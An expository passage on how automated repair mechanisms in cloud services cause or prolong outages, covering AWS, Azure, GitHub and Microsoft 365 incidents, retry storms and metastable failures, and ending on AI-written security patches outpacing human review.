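Repairs still sometimes target the wrong component. On September 29, 2026, customers in Sweden had trouble for almost six hours with Azure's OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) traces the trouble to a routine deployment that emptied the caches of an internal service at a busy time of day. The internal service then had to request the missing information from a backend program, and traffic to the backend rose to about twenty times its usual level. The backend's servers ran out of network connections.

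An automatic health check required each copy of the backend to connect to its database. Copies with no free connections failed the check, so the system restarted them. That left fewer copies to serve the same traffic, so more of them failed. The database was healthy throughout, which engineers confirmed just before 14:00 UTC, nearly four hours into the incident. They tried adding copies, processors and memory, with little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check to stop it depending on a remote connection, and the service recovered within 18 minutes.

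The Kubernetes handbook's distinction between liveness and readiness applies here. A program that cannot reach its database may be unable to answer requests, but restarting it does not fix the connection. The engineers also stopped the restarts before they understood the surge in traffic. They did not connect the surge to the deployment until 16:30, half an hour after customers had stopped noticing a problem.

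### A stale check at AWS

The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began with an automated check that was correct when it ran. The outage centred on DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into numerical internet addresses. In each region, DynamoDB's name points to hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. Their addresses and capacities change constantly, so software maintains the DNS records.

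AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan specifying which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. An Enactor applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work independently, in separate groups of data centres, so that a failure in one place does not stop updates.

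Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated DynamoDB's endpoints, the names customers use to reach the database, one at a time. A single check is enough if the updates take a few seconds, but not if other Enactors apply newer plans before the updates finish.

That night one Enactor fell far behind. AWS's summary mentions only "unusually high delays", but Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave the reason in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To avoid conflicts, an Enactor must hold a lock on an endpoint before changing it, and one that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. The Enactors usually lose these contests about equally often. This time the same one lost several times in a row, and the waits added up. Howard illustrated what followed with invented plan numbers, and in simplified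 form the sequence was:

1. The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is the newest and starts to apply it.
2. The Planner writes many more plans, and a second Enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint.
3. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock on DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. The second Enactor starts its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deletes plan 110, which is now the live plan.

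At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the main endpoint had no addresses left. Howard's team had foreseen that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, but thought this was harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not considered that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete it.

The next update should still have restored the addresses within a short time. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an engineer could return to it. The live plan had been deleted, so there was nothing to point to, and the code could not handle that. Route 53 accepts all the changes in an update or none of them, so every new plan failed along with its pointer. The rollback feature therefore blocked the automatic repair in all three Enactors. Having three copies did not help, because they protect a service when one machine breaks, not when they all encounter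 a state that none of them can process.

People had to restore the addresses, and several well-meant design choices slowed them down. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and missed the one that directly identified the cause. Many of the team's recovery tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. The DNS records were named with long random identifiers, which suit machines but are hard for a tired person to read at night.

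The outage then spread to other services, as this timeline in Pacific time shows:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main regional endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records, and AWS's server-management software starts to reconnect to its servers |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server-management software |
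| 5:28 am | The software has reconnected to every server, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers begin to drop customers' connections |
| 5:38 am | Engineers finish switching off the Planner and Enactors worldwide |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | Network settings again reach new virtual machines at normal speed |
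| 1:50 pm | Customers can start virtual machines normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

### How the AWS recovery broke other services

The server-management software belongs to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. It holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking on the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out over more than two and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but EC2 would not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers received "insufficient capacity" errors although the servers were still there.

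When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. It worked so slowly that leases expired before it finished setting them up, and each expiry added another attempt to the queue, so the overload sustained itself. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the software on selected machines, which emptied its queues.

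New virtual machines could then start, but the backlog delayed their network settings. The health-check system for AWS's network load balancers was putting these machines into service before their network connections worked. A check could therefore fail even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy, and the next check could succeed. As a result, the system repeatedly removed healthy equipment from DNS and put it back.

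This switching added to the checking system's load and delayed its checks, which triggered a larger automatic repair called failover. For load balancers spread across several groups of data centres, failover took a whole group's capacity out of service, and customers saw connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small. When engineers switched off failover, the healthy load balancers returned and the errors stopped. Failover stayed off for four and a half hours, until EC2 had recovered. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover.

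An automated repair stalled on some clusters of Redshift, an AWS database for analysing large amounts of data. The credentials on their servers expired during the outage, and automation began replacing the servers. The procedure relied on new servers being available, as they almost always are, but EC2 could not supply any, so the clusters stayed in a "modifying" state in which they could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them just after four in the morning on October 21, nearly fourteen hours after the main outage ended.

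Howard's team switched off the Planner and Enactors before it knew exactly how the first failure had occurred. It did know that two Enactors could interfere with each other and that this could happen in any region. Without the automation, AWS could not easily add capacity to DynamoDB, but Howard considered that acceptable for a while. The team had a fix by October 22 and had deployed it in every region by October 28.

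The team later searched the logs with Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The first failure it identified came about a minute after the outage began, so it was an effect and not the cause, but finding it narrowed the search. The team also built a mathematical model of the system, which showed that the original design was correct, but the code had departed from that design in small details over the years. An engineer who had carefully studied the design documents would therefore have had a wrong picture of the system too.

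### Missing data treated as a fault

GitHub, where software developers store and test their code, lost much of its testing service on February 2, 2026. According to GitHub (2026), a loss of telemetry had caused security policies to be applied by mistake to storage accounts at Microsoft's Azure, its computing provider. This stopped GitHub from creating or deleting the virtual machines that run customers' tests. The machines were unavailable from 18:35 to 22:20 UTC, and the larger ones did not fully recover until half past midnight.

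Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a remediation workflow that periodically inspected the storage accounts Microsoft manages and turned off anonymous access, which lets anyone read files without logging in. The workflow resembled a Kubernetes controller, which corrects any difference from a declared state, but here the declared state was a security policy. Some accounts were supposed to allow anonymous access because they held small programs that new virtual machines download during setup. A data synchronisation problem put these accounts on the list for correction. The workflow turned off their anonymous access, and virtual machines in many regions could no longer get the files they needed.

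GitHub describes the original error as lost telemetry, whereas Microsoft describes it as a data synchronisation problem and does not mention telemetry. Neither company explains which data went missing or how. The two descriptions are consistent if the workflow never received the information that marked these storage accounts as exceptions, because it then could not have distinguished them from accounts that broke the rules.

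A security policy can reasonably turn off any access that isn't explicitly permitted, since a forgotten public account can leak data for years, but it will then treat every missing exemption as a violation. One safeguard is to check how many faults appear at once. If one of the shop's four servers stops sending readings, that server has probably failed, but if all four stop in the same second, the monitoring has probably failed. Restarting all four would then cause the outage the loop is meant to prevent.

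As a different kind of safeguard, Microsoft applied the policy one region at a time. But a defect in the health assessment meant to control this process let the error spread quickly through many regions. Monitoring detected failures 26 minutes after they began, but engineers needed more than three hours to find the workflow causing them. They switched the workflow off at 21:18, three minutes after confirming on a test system that restoring access would work.

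GitHub normally deals with a regional failure by sending work to other regions. GitHub's chief technology officer wrote that this didn't help in February because the policies affected every region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO's post on availability* (2026) interprets his account as saying that a traffic shift contributed to the outage, but says it is unclear whether the shift made matters worse. Microsoft's review does not mention a traffic shift before the outage, so the policy workflow alone seems enough to explain the outage.

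Missing data can also cause an outage during routine maintenance. In December 2025, according to Microsoft, key-management software automatically replaced access keys that Azure's management service was still using, first in its Chinese cloud and later the same day in its US government cloud. Engineers had meant to coordinate these replacements by hand, but had left the automatic option on. Microsoft is adding a signal that shows whether a key is in use, and a control that blocks replacement if it is.

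GitHub had a similar problem on May 26, 2026, when an automated account review suspended one of its service accounts (GitHub, 2026). GitHub Actions, the company's testing and automation service, uses that account to log in and download what it needs. No newly queued job could start for over an hour and a half, and some jobs kept failing for another forty minutes. The suspension also hid some issues, comments and proposed code changes. Engineers restored the account and, four minutes later, exempted it from further automated review. GitHub then created a list of service accounts that automated systems cannot suspend.

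GitHub does not explain why the review flagged the account, so there may have been no missing telemetry in this case. An account that works on behalf of all GitHub's users behaves differently from an ordinary customer's and might easily look suspicious. The review did not factor in that GitHub's own service depended on the account.

A system designed to cope with missing data can still fail when it receives wrong data. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as intended. AWS had designed the site to ignore the separate system that supplied account information if that system failed to respond properly. But the system did respond, with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

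### Small evidence and large repairs

In all of these outages, the evidence covered much less than the repair did. The slow Enactor's check was valid for only a moment, but the Enactor relied on it for every endpoint in a long run. Microsoft's workflow drew its targets from one faulty set of data and changed storage accounts in many regions. The engineers in 2012 tested one server, without its network, and then updated seven clusters at once. Their mistake is a reason to doubt that replacing the software with people would have prevented these outages. A slower rollout would have helped whether software or people made the changes, because problems would have appeared on the first few servers.

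On March 5, 2026, GitHub moved work from one copy of a database to another in a failover. Its chief technology officer wrote that the failover "performed as expected", but an existing configuration error then left the database with no copy that could accept new data, and engineers had to correct it by hand. Testing the failover mechanism in isolation would not have revealed much about this problem.

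People often had to stop the automation before they could end the harm. Engineers switched off AWS's failover and Microsoft's policy workflow, and they changed the health check in Sweden so that it stopped causing restarts. In 2012 the threshold stopped service healing automatically. The engineers in Sweden and at AWS acted without fully understanding the failure, so being able to stop a repair was more urgent than being able to understand it. But engineers had to know which program to stop. In February 2026 Microsoft's engineers evidently had a working switch for the policy workflow, but customers waited three hours for someone to identify the workflow as the cause.

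### Why outage reports cannot give a success rate

After reading several outage reports, Lorin (2017) proposed in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person trying to fix a minor incident or unexpected behaviour in a component built to improve reliability. His first example was a 2017 outage of AWS's storage service, which began while someone was investigating a slow billing system. GitHub's outage of May 6, 2026 also fits, since GitHub traced it to configuration data introduced during repairs after an outage the day before. Lorin suggested in a later InfoQ interview that this happens because making a system more reliable often makes it more complex.

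The conjecture may well be right, but it would not show that automatic repair is a bad idea. Suppose a service would have 1,000 outages a year without automatic repair, which prevents 995 of them but causes five new ones. The repair software then causes half of the ten remaining outages, even though it has cut the total by 99 percent. As such software gets better at preventing ordinary failures, it is likely to cause a larger share of the outages that remain.

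Published reports cover only the remaining outages, so successful repairs like the shop's nightly restart never appear in them. A loop that caused four outages in 100,000 repairs would produce the same four reports as one that caused four in 100, although each repair by the second loop would be a thousand times more likely to cause an outage.

The same limit applies to larger collections. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 public incident reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "self-healing", then narrowed the 459 results to 189. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents that involved automation. This is useful evidence that companies still need engineers who can take over from automation, but it doesn't mean that 75 percent of automatic repairs need help, because repairs that worked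 without trouble had almost no chance of entering the sample.

Uptime figures include quiet periods, but they don't show what kept the service running. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who shortly after the AWS outage put availability at 99.84 percent over the previous year and 99.95 percent over five years. The 0.16 percent of downtime in that year is about 14 hours, roughly the length of the outage. Nobody can tell from these figures how many failures automatic repair prevented during the rest of the year, or how many would have cleared up without it.

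The reports that do exist are also incomplete, and companies revise them. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* noted that AWS's summary did not explain why one Enactor had slowed down or whether the same race had happened before. Howard's talk explained the slowdown. Microsoft's preliminary review of the February 2026 outage put the start of customers' problems at 19:46 UTC, and its final review moved this to 18:03. Anyone who measured the response from the preliminary review would have missed the first hour and 43 minutes.

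To estimate how often self-healing works, a company would have to count every repair its software attempted, including those that did nothing useful, and compare the outcomes with those of similar failures it left alone or handled differently. Narya's developers made such comparisons in production, but for only a few types of repair. Many repair loops already log each action, so counting the attempts may take little more than a query, but none of the companies' reviews of these outages includes that count.

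## Repairs that add load to a failing system

Every repair uses some of the system's capacity. A retry takes up a server's time, a failover moves one machine's work to others, and re-copying lost data occupies disks and networks. This rarely matters if a part has just broken. But if the system failed because it was short of capacity, the repair deepens the shortage, which causes more failures and so more repairs. Engineers call this *positive feedback*, meaning that an effect strengthens its own cause.

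### How retries double the traffic

Suppose the online shop has grown to ten servers, each able to answer 100 requests a second, and customers send 850 requests a second. If a health checker wrongly removes two servers, capacity falls to 800 requests a second, which is 50 too few, or about 6 percent of the requests customers send.

The customers' software sends a failed request again, up to three times. Let L be the demand, C the capacity and f the share of attempts that fail. If attempts fail independently, all four attempts at a request fail with probability f⁴. Once traffic has settled, the requests that eventually succeed must equal the number the servers can answer:

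L(1 − f⁴) = C

With L = 850 and C = 800, f⁴ is about 0.059 and f is about 0.49, so nearly half of all attempts fail. The servers receive every first attempt, plus the share f that comes back once, the share f² that comes back twice and the share f³ that comes back a third time:

L(1 + f + f² + f³) ≈ 1,576 attempts a second

A 6 percent shortage has therefore nearly doubled the traffic, but the servers still answer 800 requests a second and 50 still fail, as they would without retries. The retries only change which customers' requests fail and make many other customers wait.

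Retries work much better against small random faults. If one attempt in a hundred fails because of a bad network connection, allowing up to three retries reduces failures to one request in a hundred million and adds only about 1 percent to the traffic. A programmer who tests retries against that kind of fault will reasonably conclude that they work.

Retries have doubled the shop's traffic, which looks on a graph like a rush of customers even though no more have arrived. Claude mistook a similar doubling at Anthropic for demand. To tell retries from new demand, someone has to count requests separately from attempts, which is possible only if each retry carries the same identifier as the original request.

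Each of the eight remaining servers receives 197 attempts a second, almost twice what it can answer. Some will probably fail their health checks, and if the checker removes them too, the rest have even more to do:

| Servers in use | Capacity per second | Attempts that fail | Attempts per second | Attempts per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | None | 850 | 85 |
| 8 | 800 | 49% | 1,576 | 197 |
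| 7 | 700 | 65% | 1,989 | 284 |
| 6 | 600 | 74% | 2,276 | 379 |

Without retries, each of the last six servers would receive 142 requests a second. That is still too many, but less than half of 379.

### When an overload outlasts its cause

The calculation so far assumes that rejecting a request uses none of a server's capacity. If so, the overload ends soon after the two missing servers return. The ten servers can then answer 1,000 requests a second while only 850 new ones arrive, which leaves enough capacity to clear the retries. If each retry comes one second after a failure, traffic falls back to 850 requests a second within five seconds.

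However, overloaded servers usually waste work. For example, a server may prepare a page for a customer whose browser has already given up. Suppose each failed attempt uses half as much capacity as a successful one. With eight servers in use, the failures now take capacity away from requests that could have succeeded, so more requests fail, until none succeed. Each request then leads to four failed attempts, for a total of 3,400 a second, which use as much capacity as 1,700 successful requests a second would.

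When the two servers return, the shop has a capacity of 1,000 but stays down. Nothing is broken, and the shop has the same servers and customers as before the health checker's mistake.

The shop could recover by waiting for demand to fall below 500 requests a second, the rate at which four failed attempts per request use exactly its capacity. It could also expand from ten servers to more than 17. The cheapest remedy is to allow one retry instead of three. Successful and failed attempts together then use at most about 956 requests' worth of capacity, so the ten servers can catch up.

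A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has passed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term to computing, drawing on failures at Facebook. It distinguishes three states. In a *stable* state, the system recovers on its own once the trigger has gone. In a *vulnerable* state, it runs normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the *metastable* state, where it stays until someone intervenes strongly enough. The shop is stable below 500 requests a second and vulnerable between 500 and 1,000.

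At 850 requests a second, the shop's dashboards show fast pages and no errors, with no sign that the system is vulnerable. Many companies run their systems in this state on purpose because keeping half the servers idle is expensive. They usually avoid an outage, and each month without one makes the risk look smaller than it is.

An empty cache can sustain an overload, just as retries can. Bronson and colleagues describe a cache that normally answers nine out of ten queries to a database. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many queries and slows down. The application stops waiting before the answers arrive, so it never stores them in the cache, and the cache stays empty. Restarting the cache, a natural first repair, would only empty it again.

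Bronson and colleagues argue that the root cause of a metastable failure is the loop that sustains it, although engineers tend to blame the trigger. Many triggers can start the same loop, so removing one leaves the system vulnerable to the rest. At the shop, correcting the health checker would prevent this outage but not one that began with a power cut or a sale. This is a good argument for focusing on the loop, but the trigger still matters. An operator could have acted on either, and a trigger that occurs every week is worth fixing too.

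### Evidence from published incidents

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) used public incident reports to identify 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. The failures lasted from an hour and a half to more than 73 hours. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, triggered about 45 percent of them, and surges in load triggered about 35 percent. Nearly half of the failures had more than one trigger. Engineers recovered from more than half by reducing the load directly, for instance by refusing some requests.

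These counts are weak evidence of how common metastable failures are among all incidents, because the researchers searched for reports that fit the pattern. Reduced load was also one of the signs they looked for, which partly explains how often it appears among the recoveries. The AWS figure is better evidence because it has a known denominator. It could still be too low, since a short public review may leave out the details that would identify a loop.

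Huang and colleagues also distinguished loops that increase the work, as retries do, from loops that reduce the system's ability to do it. In an example of the second kind from Twitter, a longer queue of requests filled more memory, so the program spent more time freeing memory and less time answering requests, which made the queue longer still, even if no client retried. The researchers reproduced several such failures in small test applications and found that the closer a system ran to its capacity, the smaller the trigger needed to bring it down.

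Later work tries to find vulnerable settings before they cause an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a simple mathematical model, then using simulations and tests on real software to check the settings that look dangerous. The companion paper, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), sets out the mathematics. Its models describe a server by quantities such as the number of requests waiting in its queue and the number due for a retry, and assign a probability to each possible change. A vulnerable server's queue tends to stay either short or very long. The method estimates how long the server will take to recover from a very long queue. These estimates rise sharply as the settings approach the metastable region.

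A model of this kind runs in milliseconds, so a company could check a new retry limit before installing it. But the model covers only the loops that someone has included. If a client program retries more often than its designers intended, the model will still use the intended number and may classify the system as safe.

### Amazon's storage storm of 2011

In April 2011, re-copying data added load to Amazon's Elastic Block Store. The service provides virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each on more than one server. If a server loses contact with the one holding its copy, it searches for free space elsewhere and makes a new copy, which Amazon calls re-mirroring. This is sensible when a single server breaks, because the data is at risk until a second copy exists.

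Just before 1 a.m. on April 21, 2011, engineers upgrading a network in Amazon's Virginia region moved traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. According to Amazon's summary of the disruption, many storage servers lost contact with their copies at once. The copies were intact but unreachable, so here too the repair was based on a mistaken view of the system. When the engineers corrected the network, the servers all started searching for space for new copies at the same time. They soon used up the free space, and the servers that found none kept searching. About 13 percent of the volumes in the affected group of data centres became stuck.

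The network error was over by then, but two further loops kept the failure going. Requests to create new volumes piled up in management software that other data centres also used, which spread the trouble to them. A bug also caused some servers to fail when they closed many copying requests at once. Each failed server left more volumes without a copy, so still more servers searched for space.

Amazon's engineers had to switch off parts of the automation. They blocked the creation of new volumes in the affected data centres, then cut the storage cluster off from the shared management software. Late that morning they found a way to stop the useless searching. This kept the failure from growing, but the stuck volumes still had no space for their copies, so staff had to add storage. By 12:30 pm the next day they had restored all but about 2.2 percent of the volumes in the affected data centres,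 but they never recovered 0.07 percent.

Afterwards, Amazon planned to make servers wait longer between searches and to keep more storage in reserve. Both changes weaken the loop. If Amazon had changed only the network procedure, another trigger could have started the same loop again.

### Why a delayed repair overshoots

Automatic scaling, which adds servers when demand rises, should counter these overloads because it uses negative feedback. As the new servers reduce the shortage, it stops adding more. But negative feedback can also go wrong if its effects are delayed.

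Suppose the shop is short of one server, a new one takes five minutes to start, and the scaling loop orders another every minute for as long as it measures a shortage. By the time the first server takes traffic, the loop has ordered five. It then measures a surplus and starts removing servers. If it calculates the surplus from average traffic over the past five minutes, it will keep removing them after the surplus has gone, and the shortage will return. Engineers call this repeated overshooting *oscillation*.

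Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves, gives exact limits for a very simple loop. Suppose the loop steadily corrects a share k of the gap per minute, using readings that are d minutes old. The product kd determines how it behaves:

- Below about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly.
- Between 0.37 and 1.57, the loop overshoots and swings back, but the swings shrink and it settles.
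- Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last, until some limit such as the maximum number of servers stops it.

With a delay of five minutes, the loop can correct up to about 7 percent of the gap per minute without overshooting. If it corrects more than about 31 percent per minute, it never settles. Real scaling loops are more complicated, but they too must correct more slowly when their information is older. This limits the case for fast repair that Fox drew from the availability formula, because a faster repair loop reduces downtime only while its readings are recent enough to show the effects of its actions.

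Designers can also make a loop count the servers it has already ordered or wait after each action until the result is visible. In October 2025, AWS's health checks didn't have enough of these safeguards, so they repeatedly removed healthy load balancers and put them back.

Slowing down repairs usually helps an oscillating system, where the repairs work but are too frequent or too strong. In a metastable failure, repairs add to the load, and slowing them down may not be enough if they have already created too long a queue.

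### GitHub, August 17, 2026

A scaling loop must also measure the right quantity. On August 17, 2026, traffic at GitHub's data centre in the central United States reached a new peak. Services there rely on *sidecars*, helper programs that run next to a service and handle its network traffic. According to GitHub, one sidecar reached the maximum number of requests it could handle at once and did not scale up. GitHub plans to correct its scaling policies to account for the sidecar's capacity, "not just the host service". The loop had evidently been measuring the service, which still had spare capacity, while requests queued at the sidecar.

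As requests backed up, several load balancers reached the limit of network connections they could track. This slowed a login path that many services share, and users began to see errors in issues, pull requests, GitHub Actions and Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. A hidden bug in client software then multiplied the requests to one internal login address. These retries prolonged the outage for Copilot, though they did not start it.

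Engineers traced the failure to the load balancers, moved some traffic to another data centre and reduced the number of retries at the gateway. They then stopped the load-balancing programs on the overloaded machines and blocked the requests that set off retries. Together these measures produced "broad and immediate recovery". The team took both in the same step, so the published timeline doesn't show which contributed more. Stopping the load-balancing programs probably sent traffic to machines that still had room. The remaining login errors ended after engineers let traffic return gradually.

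People therefore had to restrict the retries, an automatic repair, to end this outage. GitHub's monthly report gives its length as 7 hours and 35 minutes, while *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, gives 7 hours and 47 minutes. Most services recovered well before Copilot did.

Fedorov writes that no code or configuration change caused the outage, and attributes it to a failure to add capacity before demand outgrew it. Monthly commits, the changes that developers save to their projects, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. That growth explains the trigger, but the scaling policy and the client bug were already there, and a similar trigger could have exposed them. GitHub is also addressing those flaws by introducing consistent retry limits, variable timeouts and *retry budgets*, which cap retries as a share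 of all traffic. With a budget of 10 percent, the shop's 850 requests a second could produce at most about 944 attempts.

GitHub Actions had two similar outages that month. On August 6, a routine deployment briefly took some copies of a program out of use, and their traffic moved to other sites and overloaded them. Engineers rolled the deployment back, but the failure continued, which showed that the new code was not at fault. The shop's rollback was less informative because the errors there stopped for an unrelated reason.

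After the main services began to recover, another hidden bug delayed their recovery. It assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run customers' work, and the machines kept retrying those jobs instead of taking valid ones. GitHub calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog". Engineers throttled incoming work, then changed the software so that machines stopped requesting invalid jobs. They also had to raise some internal rate limits, which by then were slowing the recovery. A limit that protects a system during an overload can keep it from clearing the backlog afterwards, so a person or an automated system has to determine when to relax it.

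On August 26, a burst of events overloaded a GitHub database. Engineers switched to another copy, which helped only partly because it faced the same demand. They then restricted incoming work by hand, at first too loosely to protect the database, and relaxed the restriction step by step while watching the telemetry. Reducing the load by hand took 2 hours and 50 minutes in all. GitHub had no automatic *circuit breaker*, a mechanism that reduces load by cutting off requests when a system shows signs of strain, and has decided to add one.

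### Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026

Traffic that moved automatically from failing servers to healthy ones helped disable most of the gateway for Microsoft's email service. Customers connect through this group of servers to Exchange Online, which provides the email, and to many other parts of Microsoft 365. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which explains Microsoft's preliminary report, traces the failures to a defect in a Windows fix that Microsoft had installed on these servers in July. The fix worked for more than three months, but under heavy load on newer servers with many processor cores, it could make the whole machine freeze. Microsoft had tested it on smaller machines with different traffic and missed the problem.

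Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna attributed the seizures to "lock contention" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). A lock lets only one part of a program change a piece of shared data at a time, so that simultaneous changes don't corrupt it. While one core holds the lock, any others that need it must wait. More cores and more traffic mean more waiting, and eventually a machine may do almost nothing else. Such a server loses capacity just when it needs more, like the Twitter service that spent its time freeing memory.

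Microsoft (2026) wrote in its final report, published on November 20, that three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft said the gateway could normally have handled this combination. According to Office Watch, the Teams traffic had moved automatically about 15 hours earlier, as it routinely does, and nearly 14 percent of server capacity was out of use. With that capacity gone, each remaining server would have carried about 16 percent more than usual even without the Teams traffic.

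The failure began at 16:20 UTC. As servers locked up, software moved their traffic to servers that were still working, and these locked up too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received about five times its normal share. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

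Moving traffic away from a failed server is right if the fault is confined to that server, such as a failed disk, but harmful if the traffic caused the failure and the next server has the same defect. The redistribution software could detect that a server had stopped responding, which looks the same in both cases. The pattern across servers was more informative, since disks do not fail one after another as their servers receive the redirected traffic.

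Restarting did not help either, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. Engineers began installing a fix at 07:20 UTC the next day, when it was past two in the morning in New York. The outage had continued long after the peak that helped to trigger it, as a metastable failure would. But the defect was still present, and Asian and European customers had started their working day, so the waiting traffic alone may not have been enough to sustain the outage.

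Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. An automatic rollback targets the most recent change, which here would have been the shift of Teams traffic or the drop in capacity, and neither was defective. The earlier restarts and redistribution had required no diagnosis, but now engineers had to find the defect before they could restore the code to its earlier working state. They then returned servers to use in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and Europe.

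Those two steps ended the outage. In its account of the recovery, Office Watch does not mention anyone switching off the automatic redistribution, which would have been similar to what AWS's engineers did with failover in 2025. But returning servers in batches let people control how many were ready before customers reached them, which the automation had not managed.

Customers' problems lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on November 13. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives this duration, quoted from the preliminary report. Redmond's own email began to work again after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft kept monitoring the system and clearing delayed mail, and did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on November 14, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

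The preliminary report, as Office Watch explained it, attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. A company can postpone maintenance when other traffic has just moved onto the same servers, so someone could have intervened, although nobody had a strong reason to without knowing about the defect.

Early reassurance that no email had been lost was also too broad. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), quoting the news site Neowin, reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. But some messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received a notice that delivery had failed. The automatic removal of malicious emails after delivery was also delayed because updated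 threat information was unavailable.

Retries saved most of the mail, because an email server that cannot deliver a message keeps it and tries again later. Microsoft extended the normal retry period from 24 to 48 hours so that queued messages would not bounce while engineers were still working, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026). A queued message can wait for hours, so its retries can be far apart and add little load at any moment. Someone trying to open a mailbox will not wait that long, so those retries have to be close together, and continuing them for longer would have sent still more traffic to servers that were already failing.

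## Security patches produced faster than they can be checked

A security patch repairs a *vulnerability*, a fault that may never have caused a failure but that an attacker could use, for example, to read customers' card numbers or take over a server. Customers can tell when a restart has ended an outage, but they can't tell whether a patch has removed a vulnerability, because the system works either way. Someone has to check the patch itself, and AI systems now find vulnerabilities and write patches much faster than people can check them.

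### From a flaw to an installed patch

Suppose the online shop lets customers add photos to their reviews. It reads the photos with an open-source library, which is shared code that volunteers maintain and thousands of other companies also use. A photo that gives a false size for itself makes the library write beyond the memory it has reserved, and an attacker could use this to run commands on the server. Repairing the flaw takes six steps:

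| Step | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software feeds the library millions of altered photos (*fuzzing*), or a language model reads the code | Machines |
| Reproduce | The system produces a photo that crashes the library every time | Machines |
| Write | A model changes the code | Machines |
| Test | The system rebuilds the library, tries the photo again and runs the project's own tests | Machines, though building a large program can be slow |
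| Review | The maintainers decide whether the patch is right and publish it | People |
| Deploy | Each company tries the new version with its own systems and installs it | People, with some automation |

Software ran the first four steps unaided in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists. Each system took a crash report, wrote a fix, rebuilt the program and tried the crashing input again, and six of the seven also ran the project's tests. If a check failed, the system used the failure report to try again. Four systems had a separate step for diagnosing the root cause, and three did not.

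Review is still slower than patch generation. When Google DeepMind announced its patching agent CodeMender in October 2025, it reported contributing 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and its researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, proposes patches for a person to review. The 72 fixes show that CodeMender can write acceptable patches, but they can't be used to calculate its error rate because the count leaves out rejected patches.

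### Why a wrong patch can pass every test

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need almost 600 years to get through them. Tests can therefore only sample what a program does, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. If a patch goes wrong on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about one chance in a thousand of revealing it.

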